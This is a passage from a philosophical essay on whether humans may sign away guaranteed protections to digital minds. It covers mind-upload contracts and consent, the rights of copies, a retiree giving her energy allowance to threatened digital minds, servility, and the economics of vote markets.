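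The table repeats the calculation with 27.5% as a more sceptical chance of survival, though the share of philosophers who hold a view is not the probability that it is true.

| Her choice | Expected years if survival is 80% likely | Expected years if survival is 27.5% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Never upload | 50 | 50 |
| Upload at forty | 400 | 137.5 |
| Upload at ninety | 450 | 187.5 |

If she uploads at forty, she risks fifty years of biological life, while at ninety she risks almost none. Waiting is dangerous too, because an accident or dementia might ruin her brain before the scan. If she is 80% likely to survive uploading, waiting is still better as long as the chance of such a loss is below 12.5%. If she is only 27.5% likely to survive, that threshold rises to about 36%. So the less confident she is of surviving the upload, the more reason she has to wait.

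Agar's point about desires strengthens the case for waiting. If she valued 500 digital years no more than 60 biological years, an 80% chance of getting them would be worth 48 biological years to her, less than the 50 she would give up. Agar accepts that uploading could be rational for people with a terminal illness, who would have little or nothing to lose.

Under this calculation, a healthy woman's best option is to wait, and a company that tells her to sign by Friday takes that option away. If a society allowed the bargain at all, it could require companies to keep their offers open.

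### If the upload is the same woman

Suppose she survives the upload. She no longer needs the food and medical care she signed away, but she now needs electricity, working hardware and a backup. She also signed away her right not to be killed, which she needs more than before because whoever controls the computer can delete her.

The contract treats that right as attached to her biological life. If she is still the same person, it is more natural to say that the right was attached to her and that she still has it in her new form. The company needed only her permission for one scan, so a contract that makes her give up the right itself takes more than the procedure requires.

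The company's promise of a long lifespan is a poor replacement for the right to life. Feinberg describes that right as a claim against everyone who might kill its holder or could safely rescue her, and against the state, which should enforce it. The promise binds only the company. If the company went bankrupt, its creditors might shut down the computer to save money, and the uploaded person would have no claim against anyone else. If guaranteed human protections still applied to her after uploading, the state would have to keep her running, much as a public hospital might take in patients after a private one closes.

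### If she has agreed to die

If the upload is instead a different person from the woman being scanned, Feinberg's defence of voluntary euthanasia might cover the scan, as long as she could withdraw until it began. If the right to life is discretionary, she could waive it while healthy because she wanted to leave a digital successor behind.

Many supporters of assisted dying accept it only for people who are suffering or near death, so they might allow the scan for a dying woman of ninety but not for a healthy woman of forty. The calculation of expected years supports the same distinction, although it is based on each woman's own interests and does not depend on a view about when killing is wrong.

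The nearest existing proposal is "cryocide", in which a person chooses to die so that technicians can preserve her body and perhaps revive her later. *Cryonics, euthanasia, and the doctrine of double effect* assesses cryocide by this traditional doctrine, under which an act with a bad effect may be permissible if nobody intends that effect and the good it does is in proportion to the harm. The article argues that cryocide probably offers too little good at present, because revival is so unlikely, but that better technology could change this.

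The upload company might seem to satisfy the condition about intention, since it has no use for the woman's death and could switch to a harmless scanner if one existed. A critic could answer that the company deliberately slices up her brain, and that doing so is killing her. Technical progress would also help less than with cryocide, because better scanners could make the upload a more accurate copy without making it more likely to be her.

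A patient who asks for euthanasia knows that she will die, whereas an upload customer expects to live. This difference could invalidate the customer's consent. A man who drinks poison mislabeled as cough medicine has not agreed to die. Likewise, the customer's consent would be invalid if the company selling the upload had proof that uploading was fatal and hid it.

But nobody has such proof, and a mistaken view on an open philosophical question differs from a factual mistake such as misreading a label. Doctors generally respect an adult Jehovah's Witness's refusal of a blood transfusion, even if they think her beliefs are false. She understands what will happen to her body, and they disagree with her about what it means. Likewise, the woman in the upload bargain can know exactly what the company will do to her brain. A right to refuse treatment is easier to defend than a right to have somebody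 destroy one's brain, but the comparison still shows that a belief others reject does not always invalidate consent.

If a person accepts that uploading may kill her and wants to go ahead anyway, her consent covers both survival and death, as it does before a dangerous operation. If she is certain she will survive and would refuse if she had any doubt, she has not agreed to the possibility of death. A company that wanted valid consent would therefore have to make sure she took that possibility seriously.

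If uploading killed customers, people could not learn this from experience as they do with surgery. When an operation kills patients, surgeons see the deaths and relatives can sue. If uploading killed a customer, the upload would still report that everything had gone well. Agar points out that it would make the same report even if it had no conscious experience. A conscious upload that was a different person might sincerely believe that it was the woman, and it would have a motive to defend the contract if it stood to inherit her house. Satisfied uploads are therefore no evidence that customers survive, and companies should not be free to advertise them as such. Companies could also be required to tell each customer that, in the 2020 survey, about twice as many philosophers considered uploading death as considered it survival.

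### Signing on behalf of an upload

Suppose the contract also says that the upload must work for the company forever and may not leave. This clause should fail whether or not the upload is the same person as the woman, so a judge could refuse to enforce it without settling what personal identity is. If the upload is the woman, she has tried to give up control over her own agency permanently, and Mill's and Frederick's objections to the service contract apply. If it is someone else, she has tried to sign away another person's rights, which she had no power to do.

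This reasoning does not apply to everything she signs. Suppose she owes $100,000 and the company makes ten uploads of her. If uploading cancelled the debt, people could escape their creditors by becoming software. If each upload owed the full sum separately, the lender could collect $1 million. It seems fairest for the uploads to owe $100,000 between them and likewise share whatever she owned. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related copies of a digital mind may have collective rights and responsibilities. We already hold people responsible for what they did many years ago, and two recent copies may be more alike than a woman and her younger self.

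That comparison works best for debts and property that existed before the copies separated. It is a much weaker basis for giving the original authority over how the copies live afterwards. Someone who takes out a mortgage at thirty and is still repaying it at fifty has had the use of the house. But if a non-destructive scan leaves the woman at home with a large fee while 1,000 copies of her do the work, the copies remember agreeing to the deal but receive none of the money.

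She is then more like a parent selling a child's labour than a borrower binding her future self. Parents may decide where a child lives and goes to school, but they are supposed to decide for the child's benefit, and their authority ends when the child grows up. An upload of a competent adult is a competent adult from the moment it starts running, so any parental authority the original has over it should end immediately.

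The upload could still have grounds to complain, even though the company might argue that the upload would not exist without the contract. If parents had a child only because an employer offered to buy its labour, the child would not exist without that offer, but it would owe the employer nothing. Bostrom and Shulman also oppose creating minds that will probably suffer, and they do not think such a mind's own approval would make creating it acceptable.

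A better arrangement would let each upload accept or reject the contract after it wakes. Its answer would mean little if the company could delete it for refusing, so it would need protection before being asked to decide. The company might also alter the upload's motives to make it agree. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that earlier saved states of a digital mind could review later changes to it and veto them. This would work only if someone other than the company kept the saved states.

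Any time limits would have to account for the upload's speed. A mind that ran a thousand times faster than a brain would experience Frederick's five-year contract as 5,000 years and a thirty-day notice period as 82 years.

### Whether uploads count as humans

Even if the original cannot sign away an upload's protections, the upload gets a share of the human floor only if it counts as human. Suppose ten people share a guaranteed fund equally, and one of them makes ninety copies of herself. If every copy counts, she and her copies hold 91 of the 100 shares, and the share of each of the other nine people falls from 10% to 1%. If the same ten people elected the reserved chamber, she and her copies would have 91% of the votes. The floor is supposed to protect humans from minds that can multiply quickly, and counting every copy would defeat that purpose.

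Excluding uploads from guaranteed protections would expose them to abuse. Bostrom and Shulman warn that somebody could imprison, mistreat or murder digital minds inside a computer without anyone outside noticing. A woman who survived her scan would lose her protection against this just as she became most vulnerable to it. Excluding her would also be hard to reconcile with two principles they propose, under which beings with the same functioning and conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist.

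But equal moral status does not require identical rules. Bostrom and Shulman accept that minds that are easy to copy may need different rules on reproduction, and that the law might limit the political power of copies from illegal mass replication. A society could apply the same thinking to the floor of guaranteed protections by asking which ones weaken as more people hold them. A person's right not to be killed or enslaved loses no value when a million others also have it, so every upload could hold that right in full. Shares of income and votes shrink as numbers grow, so copies of one person could divide a single allotment. The other nine people in the example would then keep their full 10% each.

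A drawback of this solution is that an upload needs electricity to stay alive, and one allotment might not support 91 minds. Anyone who wanted to make a copy could be required to first set aside enough money to support it.

Stolen copies need separate treatment. If a thief runs a thousand copies of a woman's scan, forcing her and the copies to live on her allotment would punish the victims of the theft. The thief should pay for the copies' support, or the public should if he cannot. But the copies should not bring extra votes to the reserved chamber, because otherwise people could capture the chamber by stealing scans.

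Even a single upload with one vote might not belong in the chamber that represents biological humans. Agar sees little chance of a stable social compact between biological humans, whose abilities would grow slowly if at all, and uploads, whose abilities could grow faster and faster. An upload that had become far more intelligent might have more in common with other digital minds than with biological humans, and it could vote alongside those minds instead. A person who uploaded would then lose her reserved vote but keep a say in government and the right not to be killed.

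## Giving up protections because a digital mind would benefit more

In each of the four trades, the human gets something in return. Suppose instead that Ruth, a fifty-year-old retired teacher, asks for nothing. The human floor guarantees her a monthly energy allowance for life, which covers her food, heating and medical care. She learns that a data centre is about to delete ten digital minds because newer versions would earn more on the same hardware. Shulman and Bostrom think economic pressure could make such deletions very frequent. By the figures in their energy example, one month of her allowance would keep all ten running for a year, so Ruth decides to give it to them.

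Whether Ruth may do this, whether she ought to, and whether anyone else may press her to are separate questions. A man may be legally free to ignore his lonely father and still be wrong to do so, and his being wrong doesn't settle whether his neighbours may tell him. If Ruth's allowance is inalienable in Feinberg's sense, she may give away each month's energy after it arrives, but not her claim to future months. Whether the law should let her give up that claim too depends partly on whether she ought to and whether others may press her to.

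### The argument that she ought to give

If Ruth lives for another forty years, her whole allowance could keep 120 digital minds running for that time, giving them 4,800 years of life in total. A utilitarian who counts every year equally must conclude that she ought to give up everything, even though she would die. The argument would be stronger if the recipients were super-patients. Shulman and Bostrom accept that a simple utilitarian view implies that, assuming everyone complied, we ought to transfer all resources to super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish once it was no longer useful.

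The argument depends on facts that Ruth may not know. An Arb Research commentary, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, argues that Shulman and Bostrom give little evidence that digital minds will be cheaper to sustain than humans. It adds that a large digital population does not show that any one digital mind benefits more from a resource than a human does. Ruth would have to find out how much these ten digital minds would benefit from her energy.

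Ruth's case for giving is strongest while the ten minds are still running, because her gift could then save minds that already exist. If the data centre deleted the ten anyway and used her energy to run new ones, some philosophers would say she had helped nobody. Jan Narveson's slogan was that "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people." Shulman and Bostrom reply that a strict version of this view would give us no reason to protect future generations from climate change, so most people would reject it. They think a weaker version, which merely gives extra weight to people who already exist, may appeal more widely.

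Even then, her duty might never end. Shulman and Bostrom warn that rapid population growth could make digital minds' claims to support "effectively insatiable", so another ten might need her help tomorrow. Under their compromise, digital minds would already hold 99.99% of all resources, and the richest of them could save these ten far more easily than Ruth could. She might reasonably say she has done her share. A utilitarian would answer that if the rich minds refuse to help, the ten will still be deleted unless she does. That answer is consistent, but it makes the size of Ruth's sacrifice depend on how badly digital minds treat one another.

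### Why giving might go beyond duty

Many ethical views reject the utilitarian conclusion. Shulman and Bostrom observe that deontological theories, which hold that duties and rights limit what we may do to bring about good results, often treat giving away one's own possessions as supererogatory (good but beyond what duty requires). The same theories often forbid taking other people's possessions for the same purpose. On such a view, Ruth's giving up her allowance would be admirable, but keeping it would not be wrong, and a legislature that seized it would wrong her.

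The Arb Research commentary suggests that this may be too confident. It mentions an argument that contractualism, usually classed as deontological, requires as much giving as utilitarianism does. Contractualists ask which principles nobody could reasonably reject, and a person facing death can reasonably reject a principle that lets others keep their luxuries. The commentary tentatively suggests that we would not have to hand most of our resources to super-beneficiaries, because they are unlikely to face death or serious suffering without them. But Ruth's ten minds do face death, and so would many others if Shulman and Bostrom are right about economic pressure. The contractualist argument might then require Ruth to give up some comforts. It would be much harder to show that she must give up the means of staying alive, because she could reasonably reject a principle that required this.

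If the floor is a fair arrangement, the allowance is Ruth's to give, just as a pensioner owns her pension even though younger workers pay for it. This holds even if digital minds pay most of the taxes that fund the allowance, which could make keeping it look more like accepting their money every month than holding on to a possession. The size of the allowance doesn't show that she is taking too much, either. The Arb Research commentary notes that many countries pay disabled people benefits that others do not receive, and few people think this is unfair. Humans who need more energy than digital minds could likewise receive more.

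### A right to keep what she ought to give

Even if the utilitarian is right that Ruth ought to give up her allowance, she could still have a right to keep it. In "A Right to Do Wrong" (1981), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron gave the example of a lottery winner who spends his money on racehorses and champagne and refuses to help a desperately deserving charity. He acts wrongly, but the charity may not take the money from him.

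This sounds contradictory because we often use "she has a right to" to mean "it would be right for her to". Pomona College's *Rights to Do Wrong*, a set of class notes on Waldron, resolves the contradiction by distinguishing a liberty from a claim. The lottery winner has no moral liberty to keep all the money, since he has a duty to give some away, but he does have a claim that other people leave it alone. Ruth could likewise have a duty to the ten minds and a claim against anyone who tried to force her to perform it.

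Pomona College's outline of the article separates this point from Waldron's stronger claim that, given the nature of rights, there must be rights to do wrong. He thought that rights protect important choices, and that few important choices would be left if rights covered only those beyond criticism. *Revisiting the Right to Do Wrong* (2017) disagrees, arguing that people can develop their moral character by choosing among permissible acts, since some are morally better than others. It instead uses a principle of caution to explain the intuition that people have a right to do wrong. The floor doesn't need Waldron's stronger claim, because a legislature that is unsure how much Ruth owes the ten minds already has a good reason not to compel her to provide it.

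But a right against force offers limited protection. The Pomona notes record a student's objection that a person may have a right not to be bludgeoned for saying racist things, but others may still talk over him. Similarly, if people may waive the floor, nobody may take Ruth's allowance by force, but anyone may urge her to give it up by telling her that she is letting ten minds die.

### Whether others may press her

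Even if Ruth ought to give, that doesn't mean everybody may press her to. If a woman ought to visit her dying father, her brother may say so, but a stranger who calls her about it every night is harassing her. The ten minds have a better excuse than the stranger because they are asking for their lives, so a single appeal from them seems acceptable.

Digital minds could write to every human each morning with an appeal tailored to what that person cares about. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI already raises more for charity than professional canvassers do, so Ruth could spend the rest of her life facing daily arguments that she cannot answer. Her neighbours might also urge her to give up her share, and an employer might prefer people who had given up theirs.

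If the allowance were inalienable, she could reply that she cannot transfer it and that nobody has a duty to do what is impossible. Similarly, when a man does not want to give his sister a kidney but dreads telling the family, transplant doctors may say only that he is not a suitable donor. The philosopher David Velleman argued that once a patient has the option of euthanasia, she can no longer stay alive by default, and other people may expect her to justify staying alive. If people could waive the floor, every human could likewise be expected to justify keeping their food and heating.

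This protection has a large gap. Ruth can still give away each month's energy after it arrives, so campaigners can ask for that instead. To stop them, the law would have to control how people use their allowances, which would make the allowances much less useful. Campaigners could also urge her to vote for repeal. A rule that made the allowance only market-inalienable would not help, because Ruth is not selling anything. Full inalienability does limit her loss if she yields to pressure on a bad day, from forty years' worth of energy to one month's.

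### What a ban would take from a sincere donor

Inalienability would also stop people who are under no pressure from giving up their protections. Most of us admire people who give a kidney to a stranger. If Ruth has thought hard about the ten minds and wants to commit her allowance to them for life, a ban treats her generosity as a danger to her. The ban also seems to take sides on the disputed question of whether the ten minds' claims are stronger than hers. She may believe they are, but the law makes her keep her future allowance as if they were not.

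A defender of the ban can answer the complaint that it takes sides. Shulman and Bostrom defend special protections for humans as a practical compromise, whether or not the best moral theory would support them. A legislature could therefore forbid permanent gifts because it feared pressure on other people, without declaring that humans matter more. But Ruth would still have to give up part of her plan to protect people who are easier to pressure.

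Under the ban, she can still donate one month's energy every year, enough to keep all ten minds running, without signing anything. But she cannot guarantee that she will continue. The ten minds would know that she might stop, and she might sincerely want to spare them that fear. She could give three months' energy in one year to cover three years in advance. The ban therefore leaves her able to do most of the good she could do through gifts like this one, but it would limit her much more if she wanted to support a project that could not begin without a promise of forty years' energy.

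### A considered gift and a servile one

So far Ruth has acted from a considered view of what other minds need, but another donor might sign the same form because she thinks she does not matter. In *Servility and self-respect*, an essay first published in 1973, Hill (1991) has some sympathy for the old idea that people have duties to themselves, and he thinks a duty to avoid servility would be prominent among them. Such a duty might explain what is wrong with servility even when a servile person sacrifices only her own interests and the rest of us seem to have no right to complain.

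One of Hill's examples is the Deferential Wife, whom Garnett discusses at length in *Ghost-Written Lives*. She buys the clothes her husband prefers and moves to a new city for his job. She does this partly because she loves him, but also because she tends not to form interests or ideals of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. In *Self-respect reconsidered* (2012), Hill explains the fault as failing to appreciate one's equal basic rights, either by not knowing one has them or by valuing them too little. On this account, a woman can give a great deal away without being servile if she knows what she is entitled to, values it properly and still decides that somebody else needs it more.

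Garnett offers a useful test by defining deference as a disposition to treat certain other people's desires as weighty reasons for action, whatever those desires are. Ruth gives her energy because it will keep ten minds alive, and she would stop if she found that the data centre had deleted them and kept the energy. Now suppose that she has spent twenty years as the assistant of one brilliant digital mind and has gradually stopped making plans of her own. When it mentions that it would like more energy, she offers her allowance without asking what the energy is for, and she would have offered her house just as readily.

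Her attitude to other people's allowances also distinguishes the two cases. Ruth the utilitarian thinks her sister ought to give too, because she counts herself and her sister equally. Ruth the assistant would be horrified if her sister went cold for the sake of a digital mind, but thinks it hardly matters if she goes cold herself.

Super-patients make the distinction harder to draw. Hill assumes that everybody has equal basic rights. Kant, on whom he draws, held that each person can value himself on an equal footing with every other rational being. According to Stark (1997), in *The Rationality of Valuing Oneself*, Kant believed that nobody could sincerely and reflectively conclude that she ranked below others. On this view, someone who claimed to believe it must be deceiving herself or deliberately ignoring her worth, perhaps to win favour. Stark finds this implausible as an account of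 how people lose self-respect. It is even less plausible when super-patients are involved, because if Kagan is right that a being can have a higher status than a human, Ruth could sincerely and correctly believe that a super-patient ranks above her.

That belief alone need not make Ruth servile. Under the floor, a super-patient's higher status does not entitle it to her allowance. If she understands that the allowance is hers and gives it to the super-patient because its suffering matters more, she is making a gift. If she thinks a being like her has no right to an allowance, she fails to appreciate a right she has, even if she is correct about who ranks higher. This test does not work well for a strict utilitarian, who may doubt that anyone has a basic right to keep anything. But the utilitarian would raise the same doubt with a digital mind that had more than it needed, which Ruth the assistant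 would never dare to do.

This distinction would be difficult to build into law. Garnett argues that a person can autonomously choose a deferential life, even though living it will leave her with less autonomy. The assistant could therefore pass every test of valid consent. If officials asked about her motives, she might tell them what she thought was safe to say. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Reason, Value, and Respect* reports Bernard and Jan Boxill's objection that people who seem servile are often pretending, to cope with someone who dominates them. A woman who depended on a digital mind for her job might describe a forced gift as an act of love.

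A society still has reason to care how its rules affect what people think of themselves. *Self-respect* (Stark 2020) describes John Rawls's view that a just society must provide the social conditions for self-respect, because people's lives are severely diminished without it. Letting Ruth give away her energy each month, but not sign away future allowances, fits this aim and does not require officials to judge her motives. The utilitarian can keep giving for as long as she believes in the cause. If the assistant begins to value herself at sixty, she can keep her next allowance, whereas after a permanent gift she would have to ask the digital mind to give it back.

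## Selling votes and other shares of collective power

Ruth goes cold if she gives away her energy allowance, but giving away a vote would also harm people who never agreed to the gift. The same is true of the vote sale, in which digital minds buy permanent control of a woman's vote in the reserved human chamber.

Democracies generally forbid people to sell their votes, and until recently few philosophers thought that the ban needed much defence.

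### The case for a legal market

Freiman (2014), in *Vote Markets*, argues that the law should allow citizens to sell their votes under certain conditions. A citizen might accept payment to vote in a particular way or sell the ballot itself. Freiman gives four arguments and accepts that stronger reasons could outweigh them.

His simplest argument is that both sides gain when a voter who would rather have $50 than her vote sells it for that price to someone who would rather have the vote.

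Freiman also points out that the state already lets citizens vote purely to enrich themselves or for an openly racist candidate. Selling a vote might lead to worse government, but so might casting one foolishly. He borrows a question from the philosopher David Estlund, "what makes you boss?", and imagines the seller putting it to anyone who wants to stop her.

Freiman's third argument is that politicians already make similar trades. Legislators swap votes on each other's bills, and a candidate may promise subsidies to Iowa's corn farmers to win their support. The philosopher Michael Sandel, who opposes vote markets, looked for a difference in principle between the subsidy and a cash payment and found none. The subsidy comes from taxpayers, which seems to make it worse. The candidate might break the promise, but farmers can allow for that by valuing a 30% chance of $1,000 at $300. Sandel concludes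 that both practices are wrong. Freiman replies that the law is right to tolerate the promise, so it should tolerate the payment too.

Finally, a market in votes would let election results reflect how much people care. Suppose 50.01% of voters slightly prefer candidate A to candidate B, while the other 49.99% would emigrate if A won. A would win an ordinary election, but if votes were for sale, B's supporters could buy enough of them to change the result.

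Most of these arguments are weaker when the sale is permanent. A farmer who feels cheated can vote against the candidate next time, but the woman in the vote sale can't, because she has given up her future votes. Her liberty to vote as she likes is also a poor reason to let her give up that liberty.

The argument from intensity does not require money. Jeffers (2022), in *Impartiality and democracy*, describes systems in which every voter, rich or poor, receives the same number of credits to divide among several issues. One of them, quadratic voting, requires credits equal to the square of the number of votes, so three votes on one issue take nine credits. People can then give up influence over decisions they care little about to gain more over others. Jeffers worries that voters would use their credits on their own interests and stop giving impartial judgements on everything else. Even so,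 humans could use credits within their reserved chamber without giving an outsider any control over it.

### Harm to people who did not sell

Freiman's first argument covers only the buyer and the seller. Freiman also quotes an example from the economist Greg Mankiw of how a vote sale can affect everyone else. Andy, Ben and Carl are voting on a public project that costs $9, funded by a $3 tax on each of them. Andy values the project at $8, and the other two do not value it at all. The project would normally lose by two votes to one, which is efficient because it costs more than it is worth. But if Andy pays Ben $4 for his vote, the project passes. After the tax, Andy and Ben each gain $1, while Carl loses $3.

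Freiman replies that ordinary voting can do the same thing. Suppose instead that Andy and Ben each value the project at $4 and vote for it.

| What happens | Andy | Ben | Carl | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andy buys Ben's vote for $4 | +$1 | +$1 | −$3 | −$1 |
| Andy and Ben both want the project and vote for it | +$1 | +$1 | −$3 | −$1 |

Carl does equally badly in both cases, and nobody thinks the law should stop Ben from voting for a project he wants. Harm to a third party is therefore not enough to justify a ban.

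This is a good reply to Mankiw, but it leaves out how sellers set their price. Ben asks for enough to cover his own tax and ignores Carl's. That omission is small in a group of three, but in a large electorate a seller ignores almost everyone's losses and doesn't even need to charge for all of her own.

### What a self-interested voter would charge

A voter who cares only about her own finances will compare the buyer's offer with what the sale is likely to cost her. Her vote makes a difference only if it decides the outcome, so the lowest price she should accept is

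price = chance that her vote decides the outcome × what she loses if the buyer wins.

Suppose 1,000,001 people vote on a measure that would cost each of them $100,000. One voter's choice decides the result only if the other 1,000,000 votes split exactly in half. If each of those votes is like the toss of a fair coin, the chance of an exact split is about √(2 ÷ (π × 1,000,000)), or 0.0008. She should therefore accept any price for her vote above 0.0008 × $100,000 = $80.

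A buyer needs 500,001 votes for a majority, which cost about $40 million at $80 each. The million voters lose about $100,000 each, or $100 billion in total, which is 2,500 times what the buyer pays.

The gap widens as the electorate grows, because the price of a majority rises only with the square root of the number of voters. If four billion people voted and each stood to lose $100,000, a majority would cost about $2.5 billion and the voters would lose $400 trillion.

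The calculation assumes that the seller is selfish, that she cannot influence anyone else's decision, and that she believes the other votes are independent and evenly balanced. The even balance makes the price high. If each of the other voters had a 50.1% chance of opposing the measure, the price would fall from $80 to about $11, and at 51% it would be practically zero. If she had no idea how popular the measure was and thought every split equally likely, the chance of a tie would be one in a million and the price would be ten cents.

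The assumption that voters are selfish matters most. A voter who cared about everybody's losses as much as her own would multiply 0.0008 by $100 billion and ask for $80 million. Pride or a sense of duty would also keep many people from selling. But a buyer needs only half the electorate and can approach the half who would sell for the least money. The chamber is safe if most people put a high value on their votes, but a large minority who would never sell cannot protect it.

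Some people do sell their votes cheaply. Freiman cites an illegal market in Dodge County, Georgia, where two candidates for county commissioner paid $20 to $40 a vote in a race decided by 31 votes out of about 11,000. By the same formula, a vote in an evenly balanced electorate of that size has a 0.76% chance of deciding the result, so $30 would be a sensible price for someone who stood to lose about $4,000. But one county race doesn't show how many people would have refused any offer, and poverty may explain the prices better than calculation does.

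Freiman finds the low prices reassuring, because they suggest that poor voters would not face offers too lucrative to resist. But low prices are bad for the people who do not sell, because they make it easier for a buyer to afford a majority.

### Why sellers undercut one another

Trusting each other to refuse does little to help voters, because a vote is worth a lot to its holder only when she expects a near tie. If she expects everyone else to sell, her refusal will not save the chamber, and if she expects everyone else to refuse, her sale will do no harm. In both cases she may as well take $1.

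A binding agreement among voters would change this. If they all bargained as one, their decision would settle the outcome, so they would refuse anything less than their full loss of $100 billion. A bare majority that bargained together would also hold out for $100,000 each, or $50 billion in total, but the other half of the electorate would lose just as much and receive nothing.

The buyer can exploit the lack of an agreement further. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó analysed offers that depend on whether a vote turns out to be decisive. Suppose the buyer promises each voter $1 for her vote, or $100,001 if the measure would have failed without it. She is $1 better off by selling, whatever the others do. If at least 500,002 people accept, the measure passes with at least one vote to spare, so no single sale was decisive and the buyer owes no one the larger sum. The buyer pays between about $500,000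 and $1 million in total, depending on how many people accept.

Levmore's *Voting with intensity* explains the ban on vote selling partly as a response to a collective action problem among sellers, in which each person's sensible choice leaves the whole group worse off. On this account, the ban gives voters the protection they would have bargained for if they could have acted together, so it can be explained without assuming that they are foolish or corrupt.

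Levmore thinks the more familiar explanations for banning vote sales are weak, including the one that a market would favour the rich. The law already lets the rich spend money on campaigns, and poor people usually benefit from having something to sell. The collective action problem is a better explanation because it applies even if every voter is equally rich.

A defender of vote markets could answer that voters should organise by signing pledges not to sell, which would take effect only if a majority signed. A voter would lose almost nothing by signing, because she could still sell if too few people signed, and if a majority signed, no buyer could win control, so her vote would have little market value. AI systems could make such pledges easy to collect and enforce.

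However, the pledge works only if a majority signs before the buyers reach them. Once it takes effect, those who signed can no longer sell their votes, so the pledge amounts to a private ban. A law imposes the same ban earlier and more reliably, and a voter who would have signed the pledge has little reason to object to the law.

Neither the pledge nor the law has to prevent humans from giving up power as a group. Digital minds could offer each of the chamber's voters $100,001 if the chamber approved the measure, and the voters could decide in an ordinary secret ballot. Each voter would then weigh everything the measure takes from them against the full payment. The buyers would pay slightly more than the $100 billion that the measure takes from the voters. The offer would still leave out children and future generations, who would inherit the result without a vote.

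### What happens when voters trade with one another

An economist might expect a market to move votes towards the people who care most, as Freiman's fourth argument suggests. *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes* (Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey, 2012) models a group whose members can trade votes with each other before deciding between two options. Each member knows how much she cares about the decision but not which option the others prefer.

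In the equilibrium they describe, any vote trading produces a dictator. Votes are worth buying only if they change the result, so the two members with the strongest preferences each try to buy a majority, and everyone else offers to sell. One of those two ends up controlling the decision.

Dictatorship makes most people less likely to get what they want. In a group of 101 people who are each equally likely to favour either option, each member gets her way about 54% of the time under majority rule. With a dictator, one person always gets her way and the others do half the time, so the average is 50.5%. The vote market can still do more good overall if the dictator cares far more than anyone else. With 501 voters, the strongest preference would have to be at least about 20 times as strong as the average of the rest. By the same calculation, it would have to be about 800 times as strong with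 1,000,001 voters.

Casella and colleagues tested the model on students at the California Institute of Technology, in groups of five and nine. Each student had one vote and would win an assigned number of points if the group chose her option. The students then had two minutes to trade votes. Prices started above the predicted level and fell as the students gained experience. In groups of five, one of the two students with the most at stake gained a majority in 62.5% of rounds overall and 80% of the last set. In groups of nine, where gaining a majority meant buying four votes instead of two, this happened in 10% of rounds overall and 20% of the last set.

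The market did significantly better than majority voting in one of the eight versions tested, and significantly worse in all four versions in which several students had a lot at stake. The groups were small and played for modest sums. The low rate of dictatorship in groups of nine suggests that buying a majority takes time and skill. Two minutes would be ample time for a digital mind to do it, though it was perhaps too short for the students.

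The buyers in the model are members of the group, so they bear the consequences of the decision along with everyone else. In the vote sale, the buyers are outsiders, who might want the chamber to approve something that harms every human in it.

Super-beneficiaries complicate the result because they might care enough to pass the test. A mind that gained a thousand times as much from a decision as the average human would exceed the figure of 800, so total well-being could rise if it bought control. This is a reason to be wary of judging vote markets by total well-being. The reserved chamber exists because humans would lose most contests decided by who benefits more, and if its seats could be bought, control of the chamber would be decided the same way.

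### Whether regulation could stop the rich from dominating

The most common objection to vote markets is that the rich would buy and the poor would sell. The philosopher Debra Satz argues that this would give the rich disproportionate power over everyone else. Freiman replies that the rich already have too much power in democracies without vote markets. If campaign spending limits and redistribution can reduce that power, he sees little reason to think they would work less well with a vote market. A limit on purchased votes might be easier to enforce, since the state counts the ballots and could ignore any over a buyer's limit.

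Archer and Wilson (2014), in *Against Vote Markets*, point out that the ban on selling votes may be one of the rules that keep inequality down. They compare Freiman to someone who wants to abolish gun controls and argues that existing measures against violent crime will work just as well afterwards, even though gun controls are among those measures. They add that giving everyone the same budget to buy votes would not make everyone equally likely to sell, because a poorer person has more reason than a richer one to accept the same offer.

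The philosopher James Stacey Taylor doubts many of the arguments for vote markets but thinks suitable restrictions would answer this objection. Archer, Engelen and Ivanković (2017) set out his proposal in *Effective Vote Markets and the Tyranny of Wealth* and test it with his own figures. His imaginary society has 30 poor people with $10,000 each, 60 middle-class people with $500,000 each and 10 rich people with $100 million each.

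Taylor would first make the price of a vote proportional to the seller's wealth, so that everyone had a similar incentive to sell. A poor person's vote would cost $1, a middle-class person's $50 and a rich person's $10,000. To stop buyers from collecting only the cheap votes, he would make them buy packages that match the population, with votes from three poor people, six middle-class people and one rich person. He would also require at least two competing buyers with equal budgets, so that sellers could choose between them on political grounds.

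Archer and colleagues calculate that one package would cost $10,303, which is more than a poor person owns. All ten packages would cost $103,030, about 0.1% of one rich person's wealth. A party for the poor would struggle to enter the market, and two parties that both served the rich could satisfy the competition rule.

Further rules could fix this. The law could allow only political parties to buy votes, require every party to take part, and cap donations or budgets at a level poor parties could match. But each rule removes some of what made the market attractive. Fixed prices no longer show how strongly sellers feel, and individuals who care intensely can't buy votes. Parties with equal budgets mostly pay for votes they would have won anyway. Archer and colleagues conclude that a vote market can't both deliver its promised benefits and avoid domination by the rich.

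Archer and colleagues do not prove that every possible market design would fail, and they partly concede this by placing the burden of proof on the market's defenders. Their argument is stronger against digital buyers, because Taylor's safeguards depend on counting buyers. They mention in a note that a party could get around the equal-budget rule by splitting into two nearly identical parties. A digital mind could do this by copying itself. The copies would have separate names and equal budgets, and a seller who compared their policies would find no difference.

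### The complaint of the person who refuses to sell

Some critics think vote selling would be wrong even among equals. Sandel compares voting to jury service, which a citizen may not pay someone else to do, and holds that both are public responsibilities that people should not treat as private property. Satz adds that citizens should vote only after deliberating together about the common good. Freiman accepts that this may be how people ought to vote. But most democrats would reject a law that enforced it, because such a law would make a criminal of a farmer who voted for his own subsidy and would let the state refuse to count votes for policies that failed some test of the common good.

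In *Vote markets, democracy and relational egalitarianism*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2022) offers an objection to vote selling that does not require voters to be public-spirited. He imagines three campers spending the summer in the wilderness with materials for either fishing rods or bows and arrows. They agree to decide by majority vote and to enforce the result. Two of them, Seller and Upright, prefer to fish, and the third, Buyer, prefers to hunt. Buyer pays Seller a small sum to change his vote, and hunting wins.

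Lippert-Rasmussen thinks Upright has no duty to accept this decision. The campers voted to resolve fairly their disagreement about what the group should do. Seller still thinks the group should fish, and his vote reflects only his preference for being paid, which the group was not voting on. Upright agreed to be bound by the others' views about fishing and hunting, but a private payment decided the outcome.

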